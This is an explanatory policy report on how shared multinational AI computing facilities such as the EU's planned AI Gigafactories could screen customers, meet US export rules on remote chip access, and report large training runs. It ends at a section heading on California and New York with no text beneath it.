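# Customer screening, training-run reporting and hardware verification in AI computing facilities shared by many countries

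## What a shared frontier facility would be, and what the controls are for

A shared frontier AI facility is a computing centre that several countries pay for and use together, large enough to train the most capable AI models of its day. None exists yet, but governments have shared particle accelerators and supercomputers for decades. In July 2026 the European Union began looking for companies to build up to seven large AI sites where many states would buy time. The operator of a shared facility must decide whom to admit and which jobs users must declare. The paying countries will want a way to check that the machines are doing what the users declared.

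### Units

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. People measure it in operations or in chips. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for large general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

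Sites use different chips, so planners measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's most powerful public supercomputer, uses another Nvidia model and counts as about 24,000 H100-equivalents. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 990 trillion per chip. Total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of chip power for export control, is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 running at 16 bits has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16).

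Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and whoever holds a copy can run the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The machines that trained the model may fill a building and draw as much power as a town.

### Who, how much, and what exactly

Customer screening follows know-your-customer rules (KYC, a term from banking). The operator, which runs the machines and grants accounts, establishes who an applicant is, who owns or controls it, and what it wants the compute for. The operator has to keep checking after the account opens, because a customer's owners and the purpose of its projects can change. Resale makes screening much harder, because the end user, whose work runs on the machines, may be a customer of a customer and unknown to the operator.

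A reporting threshold sets an amount of training compute above which someone must declare a run or a model to an authority. The total is easy to calculate, since an operator that bills by the hour already knows how many chips ran and for how long. But the total doesn't show what was trained, so a protein model and a language model trained with the same amount of compute produce the same entry. A user can also stay under the threshold by splitting one run between several accounts or sites, unless somebody adds the pieces together.

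Hardware-level verification uses evidence from chips, servers or network links to check what the machines did or where they are. In remote attestation, for example, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and an outsider can check the signature. This is attractive for a shared facility because a member state (any country that funds the facility or has a right to use it) would otherwise have to rely on logs from the operator, which works under the laws of the host state, the country where the machines are.

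Each control has gaps that the others are needed to cover. Declaring a training run of 10^25 FLOP is of little use if the declared user is a shell company, and a careful identity check on a university doesn't show what its researchers run six months later.

### What can leave a shared facility

Compute is dual-use, meaning that it suits both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. The same chips and much of the same software can be used to design medicines or toxins. EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries pool supercomputing, wants its large AI sites to be able to host defence-related research and simulations of critical infrastructure, though not formally classified information. Operators of these sites therefore cannot turn away all sensitive work. They have to decide which sensitive work is acceptable, and that takes finer judgement than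 keeping a list of banned fields.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders. It can happen from a shared facility through compute time, model weights, know-how or chips, which behave very differently once they are outside the facility's control.

Compute time is the easiest form of access to withdraw. A user abroad can rent thousands of chips without possessing any, and the operator can close the account the same day, although this doesn't undo what the user has already made.

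Weights are nearly the opposite case, because a finished model can be stolen or released in the time it takes to copy two terabytes, and nobody can recall the copy. A reporting threshold may alert an authority that such a model is being trained, but it doesn't keep the files inside the building. Keeping them there requires security around storage and network links, and a rule on who owns the result of a run. Most shared research machines let users take their results home, which is why people use them.

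A team that has completed one very large training run has learned how to keep tens of thousands of chips working in step, which mixtures of data help and which failures to expect. Its members take that knowledge with them when they leave, and no chip-level check detects it. This is awkward for a shared facility, because member states will usually want their own scientists to learn exactly these things and may regard that learning as a large part of what they paid for.

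The chips themselves can leave the facility's control. Someone may resell them, divert a shipment before it arrives, or pass on old stock after an upgrade. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them. Location checks in hardware also apply more directly to this route than to the others.

### Three ways for countries to share machines

In a treaty laboratory, governments found an organisation, fund it and let it own its equipment. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states set its rules through a common council. This form has an advantage for the controls because a single operator keeps all the records and the founders can write inspection rights into the treaty before anyone buys chips, although the machines would still be in some country's territory.

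Proposals to apply this model to AI are commonly called "CERN for AI", and none has been carried out. In one of the more modest proposals, Bas and Acelas, who work for a science-diplomacy organisation on global catastrophic risks, suggested using projects at the EU's AI Factories as a pilot to find out what a "CERN for AI" might look like. The AI Factories are public supercomputers with support services for AI developers.

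Bas and Acelas expected little of public machines at the frontier. JUPITER, then still under construction, would have had about a quarter of the capacity of the cluster that xAI had reportedly built by 2024, and a twenty-fifth of what Meta planned to own by the end of that year. The access policy then in force reserved at most 20 per cent of the time on suitable machines for AI and data-intensive applications, and prominent European developers such as Mistral had private suppliers. Bas and Acelas therefore wanted public compute to go to people the market neglects, including safety researchers and auditors, and wanted the EU's AI Office to have its own compute for evaluating frontier models. A laboratory of this kind would mostly study and test models. If it also trained frontier models, it would hold weights worth stealing and would need much stronger controls from the start.

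The second form is a federation, in which the machines stand in national centres and the countries pool access to them. EuroHPC JU works roughly like this. It counts twelve supercomputers across Europe, including Alice Recoque in France, which will not arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) also made a looser federation possible. A country can now ask for an official seal for a machine bought without EuroHPC JU's money, connect it to the network and offer an agreed amount of its time. Countries can also voluntarily lend time on their AI Factories, but only hours that nobody has already claimed.

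A federation is cheap to start and politically easy because nobody gives up a machine, but it is a weak base for controls. Unless the operators exchange information, a user refused by one centre can apply to another, and no single record shows the total computing a group has used across several countries.

Governments can also share a facility without owning it, by jointly buying time on private machines. Their rights then come from a contract and last only until it ends, though the owner must also comply with general law. The private owner keeps the logs and will normally have other customers to satisfy. The EU has chosen this arrangement for its largest sites.

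### The AI Gigafactories

EuroHPC JU opened the competition for AI Gigafactories on 30 July 2026 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Council defines an AI Gigafactory as a facility with enough capacity to take very large models from development to large-scale use. It expected this to require at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest AI Factory has. JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, so three to four times as many would be 72,000 to 96,000. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) rounded these figures up.

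| Per site | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents in the first phase, at least | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents in the second phase, at least | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Electrical power for computing in the second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money in the first phase, at most | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in the second phase, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

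A medium site would thus start out barely larger than JUPITER. The second phase depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that the EU has yet to adopt. Even after that phase, the minimum for a large site would only equal the 100,000 H100s that Bas and Acelas listed for xAI in 2024. Bidders may build more at their own expense, but on the minimum figures alone, it is doubtful that these sites will be at the frontier when they open.

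Shared frontier facilities would be large enough for the controls to matter. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, 25,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, and 100,000 would take about three. A single user with all of JUPITER would also need about twelve days, or two months with a fifth of the machine. Public European hardware can therefore already reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and users have stayed below it mostly because of how operators divide up the time.

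#### Money and ownership

The EU will pay for compute time worth up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating states must at least match that sum, so the public share is usually about a third of the equipment cost. The consortium that builds the site covers the rest, including the building and the running costs. EuroHPC JU puts the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per site.

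Press reports of the total vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The €10 billion in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) matches up to €5 billion from the EU plus the same amount from the states. Other headlines give €30 billion, which adds the more than €20 billion of private investment that EuroHPC JU hopes for. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion was committed, the EU's contribution to the first phase. Stan also pointed out that the chips remain American, so a site that Europeans own and run would still depend on US suppliers and export rules.

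The regulation allowed governments to contribute directly to building a site or to buy time on it, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital-policy group Open Future. In its guidance for member states before the call, EuroHPC JU still expected bidders to choose between these models, but the final tender allows only the purchase of time, with payments spread over about five years. This matters for the controls because it makes the governments customers with a contract.

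Private companies and public bodies can own a site together. The Spanish bid joins the state technology company SETT and the Catalan government with Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander and the software firm Multiverse Computing, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). Each consortium needs a coordinator under European control and a host entity inside the EU, but other partners may come from outside the EU, including from any OECD country. A project may also spread over several countries. EuroHPC JU gives the example of 75,000 chips in one member state and 50,000 in another, under one management. Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026) names Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of plans for the largest sites.

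#### Who buys the time

EuroHPC JU buys computing hours for the EU, and the host states buy hours for themselves. Participating states without a site of their own may buy hours under the same framework contract. EuroHPC JU told the member states that each government decides how to allocate and use the hours it buys. One site could therefore serve half a dozen governments, each choosing users by its own standards. Participation can also extend beyond Europe, since the regulation provides for cooperation agreements with other countries that cover both consortium membership and user access.

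Most of the capacity will probably go to commercial customers. Some will be anchor customers, which are large buyers such as cloud companies that may resell what they buy. EuroHPC JU allows anchor customers to run their part of the site with considerable autonomy, but the duty to screen end users still applies there. Public buyers share the schedule with everyone else. If a government wants the machine in one undivided block for a very large training run, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it.

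The kind of service a buyer gets also affects what an operator can see. EuroHPC JU distinguishes three layers of service. At the bottom, expert users get managed access to the bare hardware and install their own software. In the middle, developers work on a platform that the operator maintains. At the top, a ministry or a small firm uses models that are already running. In the first phase, half of the publicly bought time at medium sites, and 40 per cent at large ones, goes to this top layer, where users have little opportunity to train anything new. Screening and verification matter most at the bottom layer, because a team on bare hardware can train whatever fits and the operator may know little beyond the number of chips and the hours used.

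#### Where the tender stands

Bids were originally due by 12 November 2026. In October the European Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The Catalan government was still assembling the site for its bid in mid-November, when it approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026). The Commission then extended the deadline again, to 30 December, and expects to choose the winners in early 2027, as reported in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

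The tender was therefore still open in early December 2026. A winning consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start operating, so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Until then the Gigafactories' controls are only written plans, and nobody else has run such controls on a shared machine at frontier scale. So there is no record of how many suspect users an operator caught, how many honest users it turned away, or whether member states believed what it told them. Anyone judging the controls has to reason from similar cases.

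The legal texts are the firmest of these sources. They establish what governments require of cloud companies, chip exporters and model developers, though people may not carry out those duties in practice. Many countries have used common equipment at CERN and the shared supercomputers, in some cases through wars and sanctions, but they came for physics or climate simulations far more often than for frontier AI. Case reports of refusals, misuse and smuggled chips are closer to the danger itself, but successful evasions are seldom reported.

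Experimenters have tested whether an observer can recognise what a computing job is doing from traces such as its power use, and engineers have studied which checks a chip or a network link could carry out. The results depend heavily on how hard the person being observed tries to hide. So far, there are only theoretical arguments about whether sharing compute would slow the spread of dangerous capability, by giving countries less reason to build their own facilities, or speed it up, by training more people and producing more models. The answer depends largely on what the countries would have done without the shared facility.

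## Legal texts on customer screening and export licences

Governments have already written detailed rules on who may rent large amounts of computing power. Most of these rules are American and come from the effort to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. They also apply to shared facilities in Europe, because the chips there will be American. EuroHPC JU has added conditions in the Gigafactory tender. The operator of such a site would have to obey both sets of rules, which is usually but not always possible.

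### How an operator screens a customer

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) was an early proposal to extend banks' know-your-customer duty to companies that rent out compute. The duty would begin only at the amount of compute a frontier developer needs, so ordinary users would never notice it. The government would adjust this threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can control how much compute each customer gets and suspend access at any time.

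Suppose a start-up in Lisbon asks a shared facility for 1,000 H100-equivalents for three months. The operator first checks the company's registration, the signatory's identity documents and the source of the payment. These checks catch stolen identities and invented firms, but not shell companies, which are genuinely registered and may pay on time.

So the operator also has to look at ownership. Say a woman in Shenzhen owns 40 per cent of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 75 per cent of the start-up. Her indirect share is 30 per cent (0.40 × 0.75). EU anti-money-laundering law generally obliges a bank to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that is its customer, so it would have to identify her. An operator that read only the start-up's share register would see the Luxembourg company but not her.

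The operator then compares all these names with government watch lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export licences, extended several of its lists to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the extension that November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. If it ends then, operators will have to recognise subsidiaries whose names are on no list. The Lisbon start-up would still pass even if the woman in Shenzhen were on a list, because she owns less than half of the holding company.

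Checking the purpose is the weakest step, because the operator mostly has to take the applicant's word for it. The operator can at least check whether the amount of computing requested fits the stated purpose. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far more than anyone needs to adapt a small model to Portuguese legal documents. The operator can also compare later use with a written statement of purpose, and close the account if the two don't match. A military purpose would not be enough to exclude a user at a Gigafactory, since EuroHPC JU wants the sites to be able to host defence-related research, so the operator would have to ask whose military the work is for.

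A private cloud company can usually choose its customers, so refusing one is simple. A shared facility may already have promised the computing hours to the applicant's government, which will want to know the reason for a refusal. That reason may rest on intelligence that the host state won't share with the other members. The members therefore need to agree in advance on the grounds for refusal, who hears appeals, and whether the operator tells other centres about refusals.

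If the start-up is accepted, the operator has to repeat the checks when something changes, for example if the start-up gets a new owner, begins reselling its computing hours or uses far more of the machine than its project needs.

### US rules from 2009 to early 2026

For a long time US export law required none of these checks from a company that only rented out computers. The Bureau advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through a grid or cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations covered goods, software and technology, and a customer that runs its own program on a remote machine does not take possession of the machine. Chinese companies therefore rented advanced chips in third countries when they could not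 import them.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule close to Egan and Heim's idea. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

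#### Advance approval for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres abroad apply for advance approval, after which exporters could send them advanced chips more quickly. In return, officials could demand detailed information about a data centre's customers, security and compliance procedures, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) reported. The host country also had to give the US government assurances about the technology. This is awkward for a facility shared by many countries, because the host can give assurances about its own territory, but governments elsewhere may be choosing the users.

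The conditions for approved data centres later also covered what customers did on the machines. A copy of the regulations from August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade rules, includes a limit on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A customer could fine-tune a controlled model with at most 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would be 2.5 × 10^25. The operator can't check this limit from its own logs alone, because it also needs to know how much compute the original developer used. Customers could run finished models freely unless the United States also restricted such use at home, but the operator could keep controlled weights only in certain countries.

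#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. Issued in January 2025 under the outgoing Biden administration, it introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models.

Buyers in a group of favoured countries could use an exemption. For certain shipments, they had to certify that they would not transfer anything outside the group, including by selling computing as a cloud service, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. If a shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Bureau had to receive the certificate before the first export.

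The group consisted of the United States and eighteen other places, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. Spain was in the group but Portugal wasn't, so the operator of a shared machine in Spain could not have sold cloud time to a university in Lisbon if the machine's chips had come with such a certificate. The exemption would therefore have made little sense for a facility that European countries owned together.

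The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it, but formally removed it only in November 2026, after it had been in the regulations for 22 months. Anyone relying on the legal text alone would have thought that operators in Spain were turning Portuguese customers away. Likewise, the other texts discussed here establish what an operator has to do, but not how many operators do it or how well.

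#### The changes of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. The change applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. According to the bureau's summary, for a licence to be granted the recipient has to demonstrate sufficient security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States has to verify the chip's performance.

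That month the US House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill was meant to bring remote use of chips under export control. Ten months later the Bureau did much the same by regulation.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Operators will therefore have to put questions about the wording to an agency that didn't draft it.

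The Bureau kept the control on the chips, rather than declaring cloud computing an export, and made the licence depend on who will use them. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign customers. These customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, including Hong Kong. The Bureau decides applications case by case. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the 2009 position still holds, but in a much narrower form.

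In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable and the deliberate avoidance of facts, so an operator gains nothing by not asking who its customers are. The Bureau also expects data centres to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries.

#### The limit of 758 chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). With the H100's TPP at a more exact 15,824, the limit comes to:

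12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That limit is 1 per cent of a Gigafactory with 75,000 H100-equivalents and about 3 per cent of JUPITER. If each chip is twice as powerful, the limit falls to 379 chips, which a single medium-sized customer could exceed.

TPP measures speed, so the limit appears to apply to how much hardware a customer can use at once, not to the total amount of computing. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for large general-purpose models. A customer could therefore reach that threshold without exceeding the American limit, although the model would probably be well behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

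The limit appears to apply to all such customers together, since it refers to "aggregate" TPP, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. If this reading is right, ten Chinese-owned firms with 100 H100s each would put the operator over the limit, although none comes close to it alone. Morrison Foerster also suggests that companies consider commenting to the Bureau on the threshold and on how TPP is added up.

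#### Linked data centres

Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers over several buildings, because the Bureau counts linked data centres together, meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Gigafactory in several countries would almost certainly be counted this way, because EuroHPC JU requires it to have unified governance and function as "an integrated technical entity". In EuroHPC JU's example of 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another, the limit would still be 758 H100s, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

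A looser federation is harder to judge. National centres that only accept each other's login details probably don't form a unified whole, but they come much closer to it if they start moving jobs to wherever there is room. The Council of the European Union has given EuroHPC JU the mission of building a "federated, secure, interoperable and hyper-connected" network, and the closer the network comes to that description, the stronger the case for a single limit. Someone would then have to keep a common count of these customers across Europe, which would also give the federation the overall record of use it otherwise lacks.

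#### Who counts as a foreign customer

The Lisbon start-up with a part-owner in Shenzhen would not count as long as nobody in China controls its parent, because its headquarters are in Portugal and the parent is in Luxembourg. The operator still has to identify the part-owner to rule out such control. A wholly owned European subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker would count, however many Europeans it employs.

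It is less clear whether universities and ministries count. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "an entity" headquartered in one of the countries when it describes the new control, but to "companies" in the passages on later changes of use and on existing services. A Chinese university or ministry is an entity but not, in ordinary language, a company. The law firms differ in the same way, with Wiley Rein writing about an entity and Morrison Foerster about companies.

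The wider reading seems more likely, at least for new shipments. The Bureau justifies the rule by citing the danger of military and intelligence uses, and it would be strange to restrict a Chinese online game company but not a Chinese defence ministry. Still, the Bureau's explanation doesn't settle the question. The question matters more for a shared scientific facility than for most cloud companies, because many of the facility's users will be universities and public institutes. Such a facility should treat them as covered until it has a written answer. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

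The test concerns organisations, not individuals' nationality. A Chinese doctoral student who uses the machine for a university in Milan is working for an Italian institution. But if her research group runs jobs for a partner company in Beijing, the operator is giving that company indirect access, and the chips count towards the limit.

#### Changes after the chips arrive

A data centre can also come under the rule long after it has bought its chips, because US export law treats a change of end use or end user as a transfer, even if the hardware does not move. If an operator begins to supply more than the limit to the listed customers, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence. This applies even if they hold the chips but did not take part in the original purchase.

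If a Chinese company buys the Lisbon start-up while the start-up is using its 1,000 H100s, the operator will be over the limit even though it had no part in the sale. Its contracts therefore need to require customers to announce a change of ownership in advance, and to allow the operator to reduce their access immediately.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit when the Bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, which is understandable given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

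A server bought from a European manufacturer and assembled in Europe is still subject to the rule if it contains a covered American chip. Many US export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one applies however small the share is.

#### Recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The Bureau does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. A Chinese-owned shopping platform could therefore rent several thousand H100s in Europe for its recommendations without affecting the operator's licence position.

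This exemption is difficult to police because it depends on purpose, while the rest of the test depends on headquarters and quantity. Chips used for a recommender system can also train a language model at night, and the customer has a good reason to describe all its work as a recommender system. An operator that relies on the exemption must either check what the customer is running or accept the risk that the description is false.

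#### Countries with a higher risk of diversion

The Bureau also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these requirements involve monthly reports.

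A facility owned jointly by several Southeast Asian governments would not qualify for this exemption and would need a licence for its chips, while an American cloud company could equip a site nearby and file reports instead. The rule therefore gives governments in these five countries a reason to rent from American companies rather than build a shared facility.

Host states elsewhere are also at risk, because one careless operator could make chips harder to obtain for the whole country. The Bureau intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system among the possible consequences.

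### The European conditions

EuroHPC JU requires screening of all end users of a Gigafactory, including the customers of anchor customers, and prior approval for sensitive access from third countries. A cloud company that buys a large block of capacity and resells it therefore can't keep its customer list entirely private. The American rule also covers indirect access, so the operator could collect this information from its anchor customers once and use it to comply with both sets of rules.

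The Council of the European Union defines users in the cooperation agreements with third countries by who controls them, directly or indirectly, through ownership or other means. A Paris company controlled by a Canadian firm would therefore come under an agreement with Canada. This goes further than a test based on headquarters, because a minority owner with special voting rights can control a company without being its parent.

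The Council took its definition of control for the consortium's coordinator from the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, and EuroHPC JU then built a screening procedure around it. Bidders fill in an ownership declaration, which an EU validation service assesses. The procedure also has rules for new partners and for changes of ownership during the contract. It screens those who will run the machines, but an operator could use much the same forms for its largest customers.

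#### Data and foreign law

EuroHPC JU's other main concern is to keep foreign governments out of Gigafactories. All data from a Gigafactory's core activities, including metadata and telemetry (automatic measurements of what the machines are doing), must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. Ineligible foreign entities must have no access to data on activities, results and staff. The consortium must also ensure that this data is not subject, in law or in fact, to security requirements, such as export restrictions, of "ineligible third countries".

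This protects a user's trade secrets, but it also affects how members can check on one another. Telemetry is the obvious evidence for a member state that wants to check the operator's reports. Norway takes part in EuroHPC JU but is not in the EU, so it could not take a copy of the telemetry home for analysis. Its inspectors would have to work inside the EU or rely on a summary that contains none of the protected data. Countries further away that joined through an agreement would have the same difficulty.

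#### The dual-use regulation

The EU's export law for dual-use goods and technology is Regulation 2021/821. Its definition of export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, and making them available electronically to someone outside. As adopted in 2021, the regulation contains no special rule on renting computing power.

If a Gigafactory lets a company in Brazil use controlled design software on its machines, the operator may be exporting the software even if no file leaves the building. If the company brings its own program and rents only the processors, the operator probably isn't exporting anything and so wouldn't need an export licence. The Bureau's reasoning in 2009 was similar and left the same gap for rented processors.

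The regulation also covers some technical assistance. A provider may need a permit to help with a listed item if the provider knows the item is for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Advice from the facility's support staff could therefore need a permit even where the rented hours do not. The member states' national authorities issue the permits, so a site in two countries may have to deal with two authorities.

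### When an operator cannot satisfy both sides

An operator can obey both sets of rules without much trouble if it keeps the total capacity that goes to the listed countries below the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP. To check this, it identifies every end user and the user's ultimate parent and adds up the capacity that goes to those countries. All the records can stay in Europe. The American exporter will probably want a declaration about the site's customers, but this need not contain telemetry.

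Difficulties arise when the operator wants to exceed the limit or can't tell whether it has exceeded it. The table applies the rules to customers of a site with 75,000 H100-equivalents, assuming in each row that the site has no other customers from the listed countries.

| Customer and capacity | US licence for the site | Difficulty with the European conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese company with European owners, 5,000 H100s | Not needed | None |
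| European subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, 500 H100s | Not needed | None, if the EU allows the access |
| The same subsidiary, 2,000 H100s | Needed | The operator has to ask Washington and may have to disclose customer data |
| Chinese-owned shopping platform, 2,000 H100s for recommendations only | Not needed | The operator may have to prove the purpose without releasing telemetry |
| Chinese university, 2,000 H100s | Probably needed | As for the carmaker, with added legal uncertainty |

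The carmaker's subsidiary presents the clearest conflict. A European operator could screen it, find nothing wrong and sign a contract, but would then need the US government's permission to serve a company in Europe from a machine in Europe. To get it, the operator would probably have to describe the customer and its work, which is the sort of foreign security requirement that EuroHPC JU wants to exclude. If the Bureau refused, the operator would have to break the contract or risk losing its supply of chips.

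A bidder could argue that American export restrictions do not breach the tender. The strictest clause concerns "ineligible" third countries, and consortium partners may come from any OECD country, including the United States, so the clause might not cover American restrictions. Elsewhere EuroHPC JU demands protection from foreign laws in general, but only from "undue, unauthorised external interference". An operator could say that it authorised the interference by accepting the American conditions when it bought the chips. This is a respectable legal argument, but accepting it would remove much of the independence that the clause is meant to secure.

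The conflict may be rare. If the EU makes no access agreement with China and applies the control test strictly, few Chinese-owned companies will gain access to as many as 758 H100s. An operator that follows European rules would then also comply with American policy. But a consortium with idle machines and running costs to cover will be reluctant to turn away a large Chinese-owned carmaker.

The simplest solution for an operator is to write the American limit into its own access policy and refuse anything above it. This would avoid the licence procedure, but the member states would be accepting a foreign government's limit on their own facility, and the Bureau could lower it without asking them. Alternatively, the EU could negotiate an arrangement under which the Bureau accepts European screening as sufficient. The American programme for approved data centres is a rough model, though its information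 requirements would need to change so that customer files could stay in Europe. A consortium can't negotiate this alone, and it will want this settled before it orders tens of thousands of chips.

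## Legal texts on reporting large training runs

The American chip rule of November 2026 limits how much hardware certain customers can use at one time. Reporting laws are based instead on the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU, California and New York have such laws, and the United States had a national rule for about fifteen months. Nearly all the duties fall on the developer, which suits a company with its own data centre much better than a research team from five countries on a shared machine.

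### The US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It also set a threshold for computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that it required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had network bandwidth above 100 gigabits per second.

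An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so reaching 10^20 would take about 101,000 chips. A large Gigafactory with the minimum of 100,000 chips would have stayed just below the threshold. But an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and if those were counted, 51,000 chips would have been enough. An operator can apply a test like this from its chip inventory before any training begins, but the result gives no information about the users.

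Both duties ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed such reporting to be workable, but concedes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if people tried to evade the requirement. Even the claim that reporting was workable seems generous, since the Commerce Department's proposed rule on foreign cloud customers was never finalized.

### The EU's three figures

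The lowest European threshold for training compute is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this figure to help developers decide whether their model is general-purpose. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but does not have to announce the training run. The threshold is only an indication, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

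The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, at which it presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold by delegated act, without the approval of the full Parliament, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

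These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the third figure, people who modify someone else's model become providers themselves if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. They then have to document only their own changes and new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that the rule applies only to these downstream developers. If the original developer trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model and the developer's duties stay the same.

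### California and New York

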